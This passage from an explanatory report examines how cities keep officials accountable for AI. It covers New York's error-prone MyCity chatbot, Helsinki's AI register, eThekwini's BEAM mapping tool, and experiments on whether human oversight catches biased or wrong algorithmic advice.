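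Reporters chose the questions, so the test does not measure what share of all the chatbot's answers were wrong. The Markup also could not determine whether anyone had acted on them. But the errors were about basic rules on pay and housing, and at least one business owner had already noticed some and complained to a trade association.

### The pilot defence and the disclaimers

Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, replied that the chatbot was a pilot and had given thousands of people accurate answers. In a statement to Engadget for *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, Brown added that the site clearly marked the chatbot as a test product, warned of risks and encouraged users to double-check its responses.

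When the investigation appeared, the website had a small note saying that the chatbot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". But the same page described the chatbot as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". Most people would probably trust the word "official" on a government website more than a small note below it.

Even a prominent warning would not have solved the problem. Suppose a café owner asks whether she can stop taking cash because she does not know the 2020 law. She cannot tell that the chatbot's answer is wrong, and a warning that some answers are false would not help her identify which. The city suggested checking the links that came with the answers, but the chatbot often supplied none. To be safe, she would have to look up the law herself, which would make the chatbot unnecessary.

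A disclaimer also warns only the people who use the chatbot. The waiter who loses his tips and the tenant turned away by a landlord never saw it and never agreed to take part in a pilot.

The city strengthened the chatbot's warning after the investigation. The new text, quoted in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), told users not to treat responses as "legal or professional advice". When reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes.

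Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online but admitted that its answers were "wrong in some areas", according to the Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). He promised to fix it and to have "the best chatbot system on the globe". His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that had improved with time. New York University's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* quotes Julia Stoyanovich, a professor there, calling the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible".

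The city could have tested the chatbot on its own staff or taken it offline during repairs. Public use can improve software, since testers cannot think of every question, and the city did correct some answers. But by leaving the chatbot up, the city made people who wanted help obeying the law bear the consequences of its mistakes.

### The audit and the shutdown

The chatbot was still in testing in March 2025, when the city extended it from business questions to government services in general. The New York City Comptroller, the city's chief financial watchdog, examined it as part of a wider review of MyCity, which had cost more than $100 million. According to the Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the chatbot first told auditors it had no information about disposing of business waste, then gave a detailed answer to the identical question.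 Small changes in wording also affected its answers, which the auditors thought could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

The technology office claimed that over 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. The auditors objected that the office had left out some questions. Counting every question, they put the rate for August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%. Even at 95%, about 110 of the roughly 2,200 questions people asked in July and August would not have received an accurate answer.

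The auditors and the office also disagreed about what users thought. Only 70 people rated an answer in those two months, and 50 of them gave it a thumbs down. The auditors reported this as 71% negative feedback. The office divided the thumbs-down ratings by all the questions asked and got about 2%.

Neither number is a good measure of accuracy. Annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating, which would make 71% too high, and the office's 2% counts everyone who stayed silent as satisfied. More importantly, users who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain, so the café owner who is told that she can refuse cash might give the chatbot a thumbs up.

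The auditors recommended structured tests in which people deliberately try to make the chatbot fail. The office said it already did this, and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. It rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, most of which concerned MyCity as a whole, and said it had no plans to move the chatbot out of testing. The "pilot" label was at first a reason to be patient with errors, but without an end date, the office could use it to excuse them indefinitely.

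New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office on 1 January 2026 and called the chatbot "functionally unusable" at a press conference on 28 January. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had read the investigation and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. Mamdani put its cost at around half a million dollars, a tiny part of a $12 billion budget gap. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the "beta test has ended".

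Several people and agencies in New York could have answered for the chatbot. Adams had launched and defended it, the technology office ran it, and the Department of Small Business Services supplied its information. Kevin Kim, the department's commissioner, had told a panel in March 2024 that the city must not lose the public's trust "even one time". Reporters could question all of them from the day the investigation appeared, and the Comptroller could publish criticism, but neither could make the city switch the chatbot off. Adams could have done so at any time, but the decision fell to his successor, who had played no part in launching it.

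## 2020 to 2026: how Helsinki, eThekwini and other cities kept officials responsible

The UN says it built the toolbox around real cases "from Helsinki, Finland to eThekwini, South Africa". Helsinki publishes a register of its AI systems. eThekwini, the municipality that includes Durban, has used software called BEAM to map its buildings. These are probably the cases the UN means, but MoveTheNeedle.news, which describes both projects alongside the toolbox, does not say that the 2026 report uses either of them. If BEAM is the South African case, the UN chose its own software as an example. BEAM comes from UNITAC, whose head, Aline Matta, co-led the work on the toolbox.

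### Helsinki's AI register

Helsinki and Amsterdam launched their AI registers together in September 2020. The registers were probably the first of their kind in the world, according to Wray (2020), *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*. Helsinki's register began with a library system and chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about pregnancy, health and parking.

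By September 2026 the City of Helsinki's list, *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki*, had grown to nine entries. Eight were chatbots, on topics such as rental flats, invoices and moving to the Helsinki region from abroad. The ninth was the library system, which helps staff distribute about 1.8 million items among the branches. The chatbot that gave advice on outdoor activities was no longer in use.

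Each entry has a short description for the general reader and more technical detail below it. The City of Helsinki's *Parking chatbot*, as it stood in July 2026, is a good example:

| Part of the entry | What the city discloses |
|---|---|
| Contact | The Urban Environment Division, one employee's name, a general email address and a phone number |
| Supplier | IBM, whose software runs in a data centre in Frankfurt |
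| Data | Sample questions from city staff, maps of parking zones, and conversation logs that the city keeps for about six months |
| Performance | The city tracks the share of correct answers, but gives no figure |
| Non-discrimination | The chatbot works in Finnish, Swedish and English, and does not correct spelling mistakes |
| Human oversight | Staff review the logs and feedback, then improve the answers |
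| Risks | Wrong advice could lead to a parking fine |

Suppose a driver asks the chatbot whether she can park outside a friend's flat overnight. The AI identifies the topic of her question, and the chatbot follows a series of replies that staff prepared for that topic. If she agrees to share her location, it can look up the parking rules for the zone. When it cannot answer, it can connect her to an employee. Staff can check the prepared replies before anyone sees them, which was much harder with New York's MyCity chatbot, whose answers were inconsistent.

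The most useful part of the entry is the section on risks, where Helsinki names a specific harm, a fine that results from bad advice, and tells drivers they can submit a claim to the city if this happens. New York, by contrast, told business owners to double-check the answers themselves. Helsinki does not say how many drivers have filed claims or how many succeeded. A driver would presumably have to show what the chatbot told her, and the city does not explain in the entry how she could get a copy of the conversation.

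MoveTheNeedle.news reports that the register identifies the officials responsible for overseeing each system. The parking entry is less clear, because it names an employee under the heading "Contact team for inquiries", and someone who handles inquiries may have no power to change the chatbot or correct a fine. Residents can see where to send a complaint, but not who is accountable for a mistake. In its general introduction, *Get to know AI Register*, the City of Helsinki promises that a "human is always accountable" for the operation of AI, but it does not identify that person.

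### Whether the register is complete

The City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services* says the register shows "all of the artificial intelligence systems" in use and that the city updates it constantly.

There are signs that it does neither. The search box on the city's website carries a notice that the search uses AI. It appears on pages such as the City of Helsinki's *Talousarvio* (2023), a budget page last updated in October 2026. The September list did not include the search. The city may have introduced it after that, or added it to the register since, but some entries were clearly out of date. The city still described the library system as being in its "deployment phase" more than seven years after introducing it in May 2019.

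The search box is a minor concern, and the city discloses the AI where people use it. A more serious criticism is that registers list harmless systems and leave out the ones people would want to challenge. The argument began with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who welcomed the two registers. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, he wrote that the AI in them was "just ordinary digital technology" for matters such as parking and maintenance.

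In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) replied that the registers covered only a limited number of systems. They also objected to normalizing AI by separating it from its context and politics, which they argued encourages "ethics theater". For example, a city might win praise for explaining a chatbot that recommends books while telling residents nothing about software that affects their benefits.

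The criticism fits Helsinki's list better than Amsterdam's. None of Helsinki's nine entries describes software that decides, or helps an official decide, what a person will receive or pay. This could mean that Helsinki does not use AI for such decisions, which would be to its credit, or that it does and has not listed the systems. To find out which, an outsider would have to compare the register with the city's contracts and software inventories. A city that wanted people to trust its register could pay an auditor to do this every year.

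Amsterdam's register, by contrast, opened with an algorithm that prioritised reports for investigation, and the city later added Smart Check, its welfare screening software. Neither system is harmless, so the register itself is Amsterdam's best reply to the charge that it listed only harmless ones. The Regional Studies Association praises the register as a "living instrument" that the city updates as its systems evolve. That praise is too generous, because the city never added the results of the Smart Check pilot.

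In April 2026, Helsinki's Urban Environment Division invited suppliers to discuss cameras that read number plates (City of Helsinki, *Kutsu markkinavuoropuheluun*, 2026). The division stressed that this was not a call for tenders, so it may never buy them. If it uses them to fine drivers, people will have far more reason to contest the results than they have with a library chatbot. A prompt and detailed entry on the cameras would therefore be better evidence that the register works than any of the nine entries on the September list.

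### Whether anyone reads registers or uses them

Other cities have copied the idea without waiting for evidence that it works. Vidal D'oleo (2024) reports in *Case Studies of Urban AI Governance Frameworks* that seven European cities developed a common standard for describing algorithms, based on the one that Amsterdam and Helsinki used. Barcelona planned a register that would classify its algorithms by risk and give a public contact point for each one, but had not fully implemented it by December 2024. New York planned a directory of the AI tools it had bought, for use by its agencies and not by residents. The directory could help officials avoid buying the same tool twice.

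No one seems to have published how many residents read the Amsterdam or Helsinki register, or how many used an entry to challenge a decision. Page views alone would not show this, because many readers are probably researchers, journalists and officials from other cities. Helsinki asks visitors whether the information in an entry was useful, and the replies could at least show whether people understood it.

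A register could be useful even if few people read it. If a journalist finds a risky system in it and writes about it, thousands of people who never open the register may benefit. To publish an entry, a department also has to write down what its software does and who supplied it. These benefits are plausible, but they differ from what cities usually promise, which is that residents can see how AI affects them and respond.

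Residents also need a procedure for challenging decisions. Amsterdam has one for objections to algorithms, with guidelines for the staff who handle them. Vidal D'oleo lists it separately from the register. The Regional Studies Association found that a tool in another city gave people no routine way to ask questions or appeal.

### What Helsinki has to tell residents

People have to think of looking for a register, but guidance that Helsinki issued on 27 October 2026 requires city services to disclose AI where residents encounter it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the duty applies when AI affects a customer's service, the processing of their case, or content the city publishes. Digital services have to show the notice on the screen, as the search box does. A person also has to check information before the city publishes it.

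The rule about case processing is the most important for accountability. If software sorted the applications for daycare places, the city has to tell a parent who applied, even if she never used a chatbot. She then knows to ask what the software did. The guidance, as MoveTheNeedle.news describes it, does not require the notice to name an official or explain how to appeal. The city could easily add a name and a phone number.

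Helsinki had already adopted principles for AI in its communications in March, promising to use it "while ensuring accountability, transparency and trust" (City of Helsinki, 2026). The requirement for a human check suits web pages, brochures and chatbots with prepared replies, because staff can read the text before the public does. Staff could not check a chatbot that composes a new answer to each question in the same way, because the user sees the answer as soon as the software produces it. If Helsinki adopts such chatbots, it will need another safeguard, such as regular tests with questions to which staff know the answers.

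The European Union's AI Act has required organisations to tell people about certain uses of AI since 2 August 2026, according to Traficom's *More transparency now required when AI is used* (2026). Traficom, the transport and communications agency, is the main authority that supervises these duties in Finland. Helsinki's guidance came twelve weeks after they took effect, so the city was probably responding to the law at least in part.

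Researchers have begun to check whether public bodies comply. *Examining Transparency Requirements for AI-Based Chatbots and Websites* (Vesala, Rauti and colleagues, 2026) assessed how well 12 chatbots met the duties in the AI Act and data protection law. The chatbots were on the websites of Finland's wellbeing services counties, the regional bodies that run health and social care. This kind of study can establish whether a notice exists and contains the right information, but finding out whether patients see it or act differently afterwards would require studying the patients.

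### How BEAM maps eThekwini

eThekwini has more informal settlements than any other municipality in South Africa. UNITAC counts over 580, with about 314,000 households, and estimates that it would take nearly 80 years to clear the backlog through conventional housing projects. Many of the homes are shacks that residents built without an approved plan, so the city may have no record of them. The national census could fill some of the gaps, but it takes place only every ten years, and the government uses it to allocate money for urban development.

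City staff used to map these homes by marking each structure on aerial photographs by hand and surveying on the ground. To speed this up, UNITAC worked with the municipality to develop BEAM, the Building and Establishment Automated Mapper, under a programme funded by the German foreign ministry. UNITAC's *Mapping informal settlements with AI* says that mapping the whole city used to take several months and now takes 72 hours.

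BEAM uses deep learning, a method in which software learns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. People first outline the buildings on a set of aerial images. The software learns from these examples to tell roofs from roads, yards and bare ground. A planner then uploads new images, and BEAM draws an outline, called a footprint, around everything it classifies as a roof. UNITAC's *Upgrading informal settlements using Artificial Intelligence for better city planning* describes the tool as open source, so other cities can use and adapt it.

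BEAM drew 1,530,546 building footprints in eThekwini. They cover every kind of building, including factories, schools and suburban houses, so the total is not a count of informal homes. In December 2025 BEAM could not yet distinguish formal buildings from informal ones, but UNITAC was working on adding this. The 2022 census recorded 1,122,738 households, about 400,000 fewer than the number of footprints, but the gap does not mean that the census missed that many homes. UNITAC warns against comparing the two figures because a household is a group of people and a footprint is the outline of a roof.

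Neither UNITAC nor the summary of *BEAM*, Hathorn and Naue's 2025 conference paper on the project, gives an accuracy figure for eThekwini. Describing the accuracy would take at least two numbers. Suppose a surveyor counts 100 homes in a settlement, and the BEAM tool draws 90 footprints, 80 of which match a real home. It has found 80% of the homes, and 89% of its footprints are correct. A planner who wants to know how many people lack water cares most about the first number, because the other 20 homes are missing from the map.

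BEAM probably makes most of its mistakes in informal settlements. According to slides that ITU (2025) published on eThekwini, many of the settlements have more than 200 dwellings per hectare. That leaves less than 50 square metres of land for each home, including paths. Roofs that close together may touch, and the software could record two homes as one.

The best evidence that BEAM works comes from Cape Town, where UNITAC used it to look for informal homes in the backyards of formal houses. BEAM found 822,390 building footprints missing from the city's database, where an earlier deep-learning model had overlooked many informal structures. City staff checked on the ground and found that most of the additional structures were informal dwellings. The check is useful because the city carried it out, but UNITAC does not say how many structures the staff visited or how many homes BEAM missed.

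### What planners decide, and what a map can expose

Planners in eThekwini decide which settlements get water, roads and toilets, which ones the city upgrades where they stand, and which residents have to move. They have to justify those choices to the public. BEAM does not rank settlements or recommend where to spend money. According to the ITU slides, the city has put 361 settlements, with over 260,000 households, in the category for gradual improvement with essential services. It has earmarked less than 14% of households for relocation, mostly because their sites are unsafe.

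eThekwini Municipality's *Appendix 12* (2025) lists the settlements one by one, with an estimated number of households and a provisional category for each. The entry for 1726 Road in Umlazi has 216 households and, in place of a category, three question marks. A better map can help a planner estimate how many homes are there, but someone at the city still has to decide what should happen to them.

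Even so, an error in the map can affect a decision without any official noticing. Two settlements might each have 500 homes, but BEAM might count 480 buildings in the first and only 350 in the second, which is more crowded and has roofs that touch. If the city installs one water tap for every 10 buildings counted, the first settlement gets 48 taps and the second gets 35, even though the planner applied the same formula to both. Checking a sample of homes on the ground before using the counts would reveal the undercount.

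A map also shows the authorities where people live, and residents may have good reason to fear this. About 30% of the land under the settlements is privately owned, and the city owns only 18%. A landowner who sees new roofs on a map could go to court to evict the residents. The city could use the same map to find new shacks and demolish them before more people arrive. UNITAC gave Cape Town the outlines of backyard dwellings, which officials could use to plan sewers or to penalise homeowners who built without permission.

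Keeping people off the map would not protect them well either. UNITAC argues that unrecorded residents are "invisible" to the officials who plan services, and the city needs current data to secure national funding for free basic services. Since BEAM is open source, a landowner with good aerial images could also run it without the city's help. A more practical protection is a rule limiting the city's use of the data, such as a ban on using building footprints as grounds for eviction.

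At the start of the project, UNITAC held an advisory meeting with representatives of settlement residents, human rights groups, officials and academics, partly to assess risks. UNITAC's *Leveraging local expertise to enhance urban sustainability with BEAM* adds that experts in data governance took part. UNITAC does not say which risks participants raised, or whether the city agreed to any limits on using the data. Its accounts mention no eviction based on BEAM, though a developer might not report one on its own website.

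### The Hague's refusal and Riga's inspector

The Hague decided not to use AI to classify job applicants because it judged the risk of bias too high, according to *How European cities are making AI work for people* (2026), an article by the city network Eurocities in Cities Today. If such software reproduced the prejudices of past recruiters, a rejected applicant would have little chance of finding out. The city continues to explore AI for other purposes, such as delivering services.

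This decision looks sound, since a city can hire people without such software. But recruiters can be biased too, and Eurocities does not report how The Hague checks their choices. Amsterdam faced the same difficulty when it returned to caseworkers after Smart Check.

Riga uses AI in traffic control, where it can help prepare evidence of an offence, but a police inspector makes the final decision on the penalty. Arnis Gulbis, who directs the city's digital agency, told Eurocities that AI "cannot replace public responsibility". The rule gives a driver an identifiable official to hold responsible, which Helsinki's parking entry does not quite do. It also lets the inspector stop a mistaken penalty before it is imposed. But if the software also selects which incidents the inspector sees, the inspector will not know about those it left out and could not tell whether it monitors some neighbourhoods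 more closely than others.

By contrast, the Finnish municipality of Humppila gave AI tasks that had belonged to its administrative director and its technical director, according to Demokraatti's *Tutkinta käyntiin* (2026). In September 2026 Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo, a deputy parliamentary ombudsman, decided to investigate on her own initiative, although she did not suspect misconduct. She wants to know which tasks the municipality gives to AI and who is responsible for decisions that a computer makes. In Riga, drivers can find out who is responsible for such decisions from the city's own rule.

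More evidence is needed to tell whether Riga's rule and the practices in Helsinki and eThekwini work. Helsinki could publish how many drivers claimed back a fine after bad advice and how many got their money. eThekwini could compare how long settlements waited for water and toilets before and after it had BEAM. Riga could publish how often inspectors reject the evidence that the software helped prepare, which Eurocities does not report. If they reject 1% of cases, the evidence may be excellent, or the inspectors may be approving whatever they receive. To find out which, the city would have to give a sample of the approved cases to a second inspector who does not know the first one's decision.

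## What research found about officials overseeing AI

Unlike Riga's records, experiments can measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Researchers give people recommendations, knowing in advance which ones are wrong, and count how often people follow them. These experiments test the toolbox's underlying assumption that officials can control decisions that AI has helped to shape.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

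Many governments allow algorithms in serious decisions as long as a person oversees them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argued that this condition can do more harm than good. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restricted decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stressed that staff kept their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" oversight without defining the word precisely.

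His argument runs as follows:

1. Governments accept the risks of an algorithm on the condition that a person oversees it.
2. The condition protects the public only if that person can recognise bad output and correct it.
3. Most research finds that people do this poorly.
4. Oversight rules therefore make flawed systems look safe, and agencies adopt systems they should have rejected.
5. When a system causes harm, the overseer takes the blame, and the people who chose the system escape it.

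The argument depends mostly on the third step. Some of the evidence for it concerns automation bias, which can lead people to follow bad advice from software or fail to act when the software doesn't prompt them. An engineer might approve repairs to a sound road because the software ranked it first, or miss a ruined street because the software left it off the list. Green also cites London police who used live facial recognition and judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

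Green also argues that even officials with full authority to overrule software can use that authority badly. Green cites evidence that judges in several parts of the United States often overruled software that estimated the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. They mostly did so to detain people the software had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

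For the fourth step, Green turns to a 2016 case, *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence. If it is allowed to change some, the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough for that. This seems right, and it applies equally to a city that defends its welfare software by promising that staff make up their own minds.

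Green wanted algorithms to be supervised, but he proposed that an agency first justify in writing why it should use one, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. He would let the software do most of the work where a decision needs little discretion and tests show that the software is reliable, as might be true of distributing library books. He would keep the software out where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is unreliable. In the cases between, people would decide alone unless trials showed that the software helped them.

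His model for the approval stage is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. Amsterdam's councillors heard about the Smart Check pilot only in the month it was due to start.

### Replies to Green

The best counterexample comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff who answer a child abuse hotline see a score that predicts whether a child will later be removed from home. De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied a period when the tool had displayed some incorrect scores and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Green acknowledges this result but treats it as an exception. The staff probably succeeded partly because they had also heard the caller's account and could check the score against it.

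A second reply is that many of the experiments tested the wrong people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. These participants had an incentive to hurry and judged matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. The tally is rough (the breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten), but the pattern is a good reason not to assume that benefits officers behave like Mechanical Turk workers.

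Goldsmith and Yang (2025), of Harvard's Bloomberg Center for Cities, are more hopeful about what AI does to an official's job. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, they argue that AI can take over routine work and supply better information, so that officials can concentrate on cases that need judgement. In their view, discretion moves to other parts of the job rather than disappearing. They warn that it may move where supervisors cannot see it, and that staff may manipulate data to protect their independence. Their argument is conceptual, so it needs evidence that AI does free officials' time.

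These replies weaken Green's third step, since trained staff with their own information can catch errors. They weaken his proposal much less, because if oversight works in Allegheny and fails in London, a city has more reason to test it before relying on it.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

An official who agrees with a machine may be deferring to it, or may have already held the same view. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tried to separate these explanations in three experiments in the Netherlands, described in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants assessed teachers with the help of predictions that contradicted other evidence about the teachers' performance. Some learned that the predictions came from an algorithm, and others that they came from a human expert. Automation bias would have led the first group to follow the predictions more often.

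In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first experiment, the 605 participants were not significantly more likely to follow a prediction about a teacher's performance when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result but also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a minority that faces negative stereotypes. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits a stereotype. The effect did not differ significantly between algorithmic and expert advice.

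The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Their explanation is plausible but hard to check. Civil servants asked about ethnicity soon after such a scandal might also be more careful in a survey than at work.

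Participants showed no automation bias, meaning they trusted the algorithm no more than a human expert, but they may still have trusted both too much. If so, an official could accept a wrongful flag against a resident as readily as a colleague's mistaken judgment.

Selective adherence could make a human check unfair even if the software treats everyone alike. Suppose a program wrongly flags 10 applicants from the majority and 10 from a minority. An official reviews all 20 and clears 8 of the majority applicants but only 4 of the minority applicants, so 2 majority and 6 minority applicants face an investigation. The official has corrected 12 errors but introduced a bias that the software did not have.

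### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published the experiment in 2024 as *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the first of three stages, they recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, a task that stood for performance at work. They also received 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

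Next, the researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair model and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told those with a model which kind it was, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

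The professionals mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more money. They followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one.

The advice still changed the outcome. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it turned into discrimination against women. The fair model did not remove bias based on nationality. A slight influence on each choice can shift the overall outcome. If people would otherwise split evenly between two applicants, advice that raises the recommended applicant's share to 55% changes 50 of every 1,000 choices, all in the same direction.

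Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences and followed the generic model more when it agreed with them. Their figures only partly support this, because participants' preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they used the fair model, the generic model or no model. The study offers stronger evidence that a warning and a person with full power to disagree did not stop the generic model from discriminating. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Joint Research Centre, drew the same lesson for policymakers, that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

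In an American experiment, people followed biased AI more closely than the European professionals did. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes participants who picked job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, they chose three of five candidates for interview, and the four qualified ones had equal credentials. These equal credentials may explain much of the difference, because they gave participants little reason to reject the AI's choice, whereas the European professionals could point to a better interview or a higher level of education.

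### Caseworkers and language models

The chatbots that cities now buy use language models, which write fluently even when their answers are wrong. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured how such answers affect caseworkers who help people apply for food assistance. Between May and July 2025, they gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles a test of 45 difficult questions on the programme's rules. A control group of 31 answered without the chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had deliberately made a set number of these suggestions wrong.

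| Accuracy of the chatbot | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even the poor chatbots helped, but caseworkers rejected some good advice. A caseworker who copied every suggestion from the best chatbots would have scored at least 96%, while the average score was 20 points lower.

Caseworkers also accepted bad advice. On the 35 questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% without a chatbot, 73% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, which about three-quarters of the control group answered correctly. On those questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, though this estimate is less certain than the others because only four of the 35 questions were easy.

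Gosciak and colleagues also asked caseworkers how accurate they thought their chatbot was. Their estimates had almost no relationship to its actual accuracy (the correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). Caseworkers reported following about 70% of suggestions regardless of how accurate the chatbot was. Some agreed with it more than others, and they scored better because even the worst chatbot was about as accurate as an unaided caseworker.

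This is a problem for any city that relies on staff to notice when a chatbot is unreliable. However, the test was harder than real work in one way, because the researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, while a careful official could consult the rules. It was also easier, because nobody had to work out what to ask the chatbot. The caseworkers also advised applicants and did not decide their claims.

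In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department on a trial with adjudicators, the people who decide unemployment benefit claims. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator has to question them. The researchers built a system that suggests topics and drafts the questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. They used real past claims to compare the work of adjudicators with the system, adjudicators without it, and the system alone. Quality assurance staff assessed the results.

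Adjudicators who worked without AI during the trial did just as well and just as quickly as those who used the system. Adjudicators liked the system, and the questions were much better than those in the department's old files, which would have been enough for many agencies to buy it. But that improvement may have come from people knowing that their work would be examined. The system may have made adjudicators more consistent with each other, which would matter to claimants whose result depends on who handles their case. Goldsmith and Yang's argument requires the system to free up time, and it did not.

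The system influenced which facts were collected, and a final human decision cannot easily repair gaps in them. If the system never suggests asking about unsafe working conditions, and the adjudicator does not think of it, the file will contain nothing about them. The adjudicator is still free to decide, but on incomplete facts. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in child welfare, where language models failed to detect cases that were coming to need a social worker's judgement, the very cases practitioners would have wanted help with.

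The clearest evidence that officials' judgment helps comes from Peru's environmental enforcement agency. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts case lists drawn up by either a manager or an algorithm. Analysts with the algorithm's lists finished 5 percentage points fewer cases on time. Managers had been using their discretion to match work to staff, probably using knowledge that was not in the data. Separately, suggesting a completion date for a case raised timely completion by about 4 points, nearly as much as the algorithm had lowered it. The experiment is unusually valuable because it took place in a working agency, but the algorithm replaced the managers, so the results do not show how well they would have corrected its lists.

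### Blame without control

In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. Green recounts that all three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but still blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the department had disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

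The detective should have looked for more evidence, because a match is very weak evidence if only 4 in 100 are right. But he did not choose the system, and disciplining him did nothing to protect the next person it misidentified. The chief and the suppliers, who assigned the blame, could have stopped the system's use.

This arrangement suits an agency because it lets the agency defend its software in two ways. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics objected, the service called the algorithm a "second opinion" that staff had to review. It could then credit the software for successes and blame staff for failures.

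The risk of blame can also change how officials decide. Suppose software flags a benefits applicant for investigation, and the officer thinks the flag is mistaken. Agreeing is still safer for her, because if the investigation finds nothing, she can say that the software recommended it, but if she wrongly clears the applicant, she has to explain why she ignored the software. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility.

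Other research suggests that accountability weakens automation bias. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and use more information. Direct contact with the people affected might have the same effect. The two sets of findings are compatible if the effect of accountability depends on which decisions an official has to explain. Allegheny County requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval when staff override its tool. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes disagreeing with the tool more work than agreeing. A city could ask for a short reason in both cases and not accept "the software flagged it" as one.

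### Whether officials understand what they review

Meaningful human control requires people to understand an output well enough to question it. Software is usually designed to provide explanations for this purpose, but the evidence that they help is poor. Green cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use predictions better, and others in which they made people trust wrong recommendations more. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic model still influenced professionals even though they could see how gender and nationality had affected each grade.

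Knowing the subject seems to help officials more than knowing the software, because it gives them an independent basis for disagreeing. But it is no guarantee, as the caseworkers' results on easy questions show. According to Green, training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, so Amsterdam's training for Smart Check staff was sensible but could not have been enough.

A more promising method is to ask people for a preliminary decision before they see the software's advice. Green cites experiments in which this improved results. Officials have to form their own opinion first, which they can then compare with the recommendation. This takes extra time, though, and many cities buy software to save time. Gosciak and colleagues suggest having chatbots quote the relevant rule word for word so that caseworkers can check it, but they had not yet shown whether this improves accuracy.

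### Whether they have time

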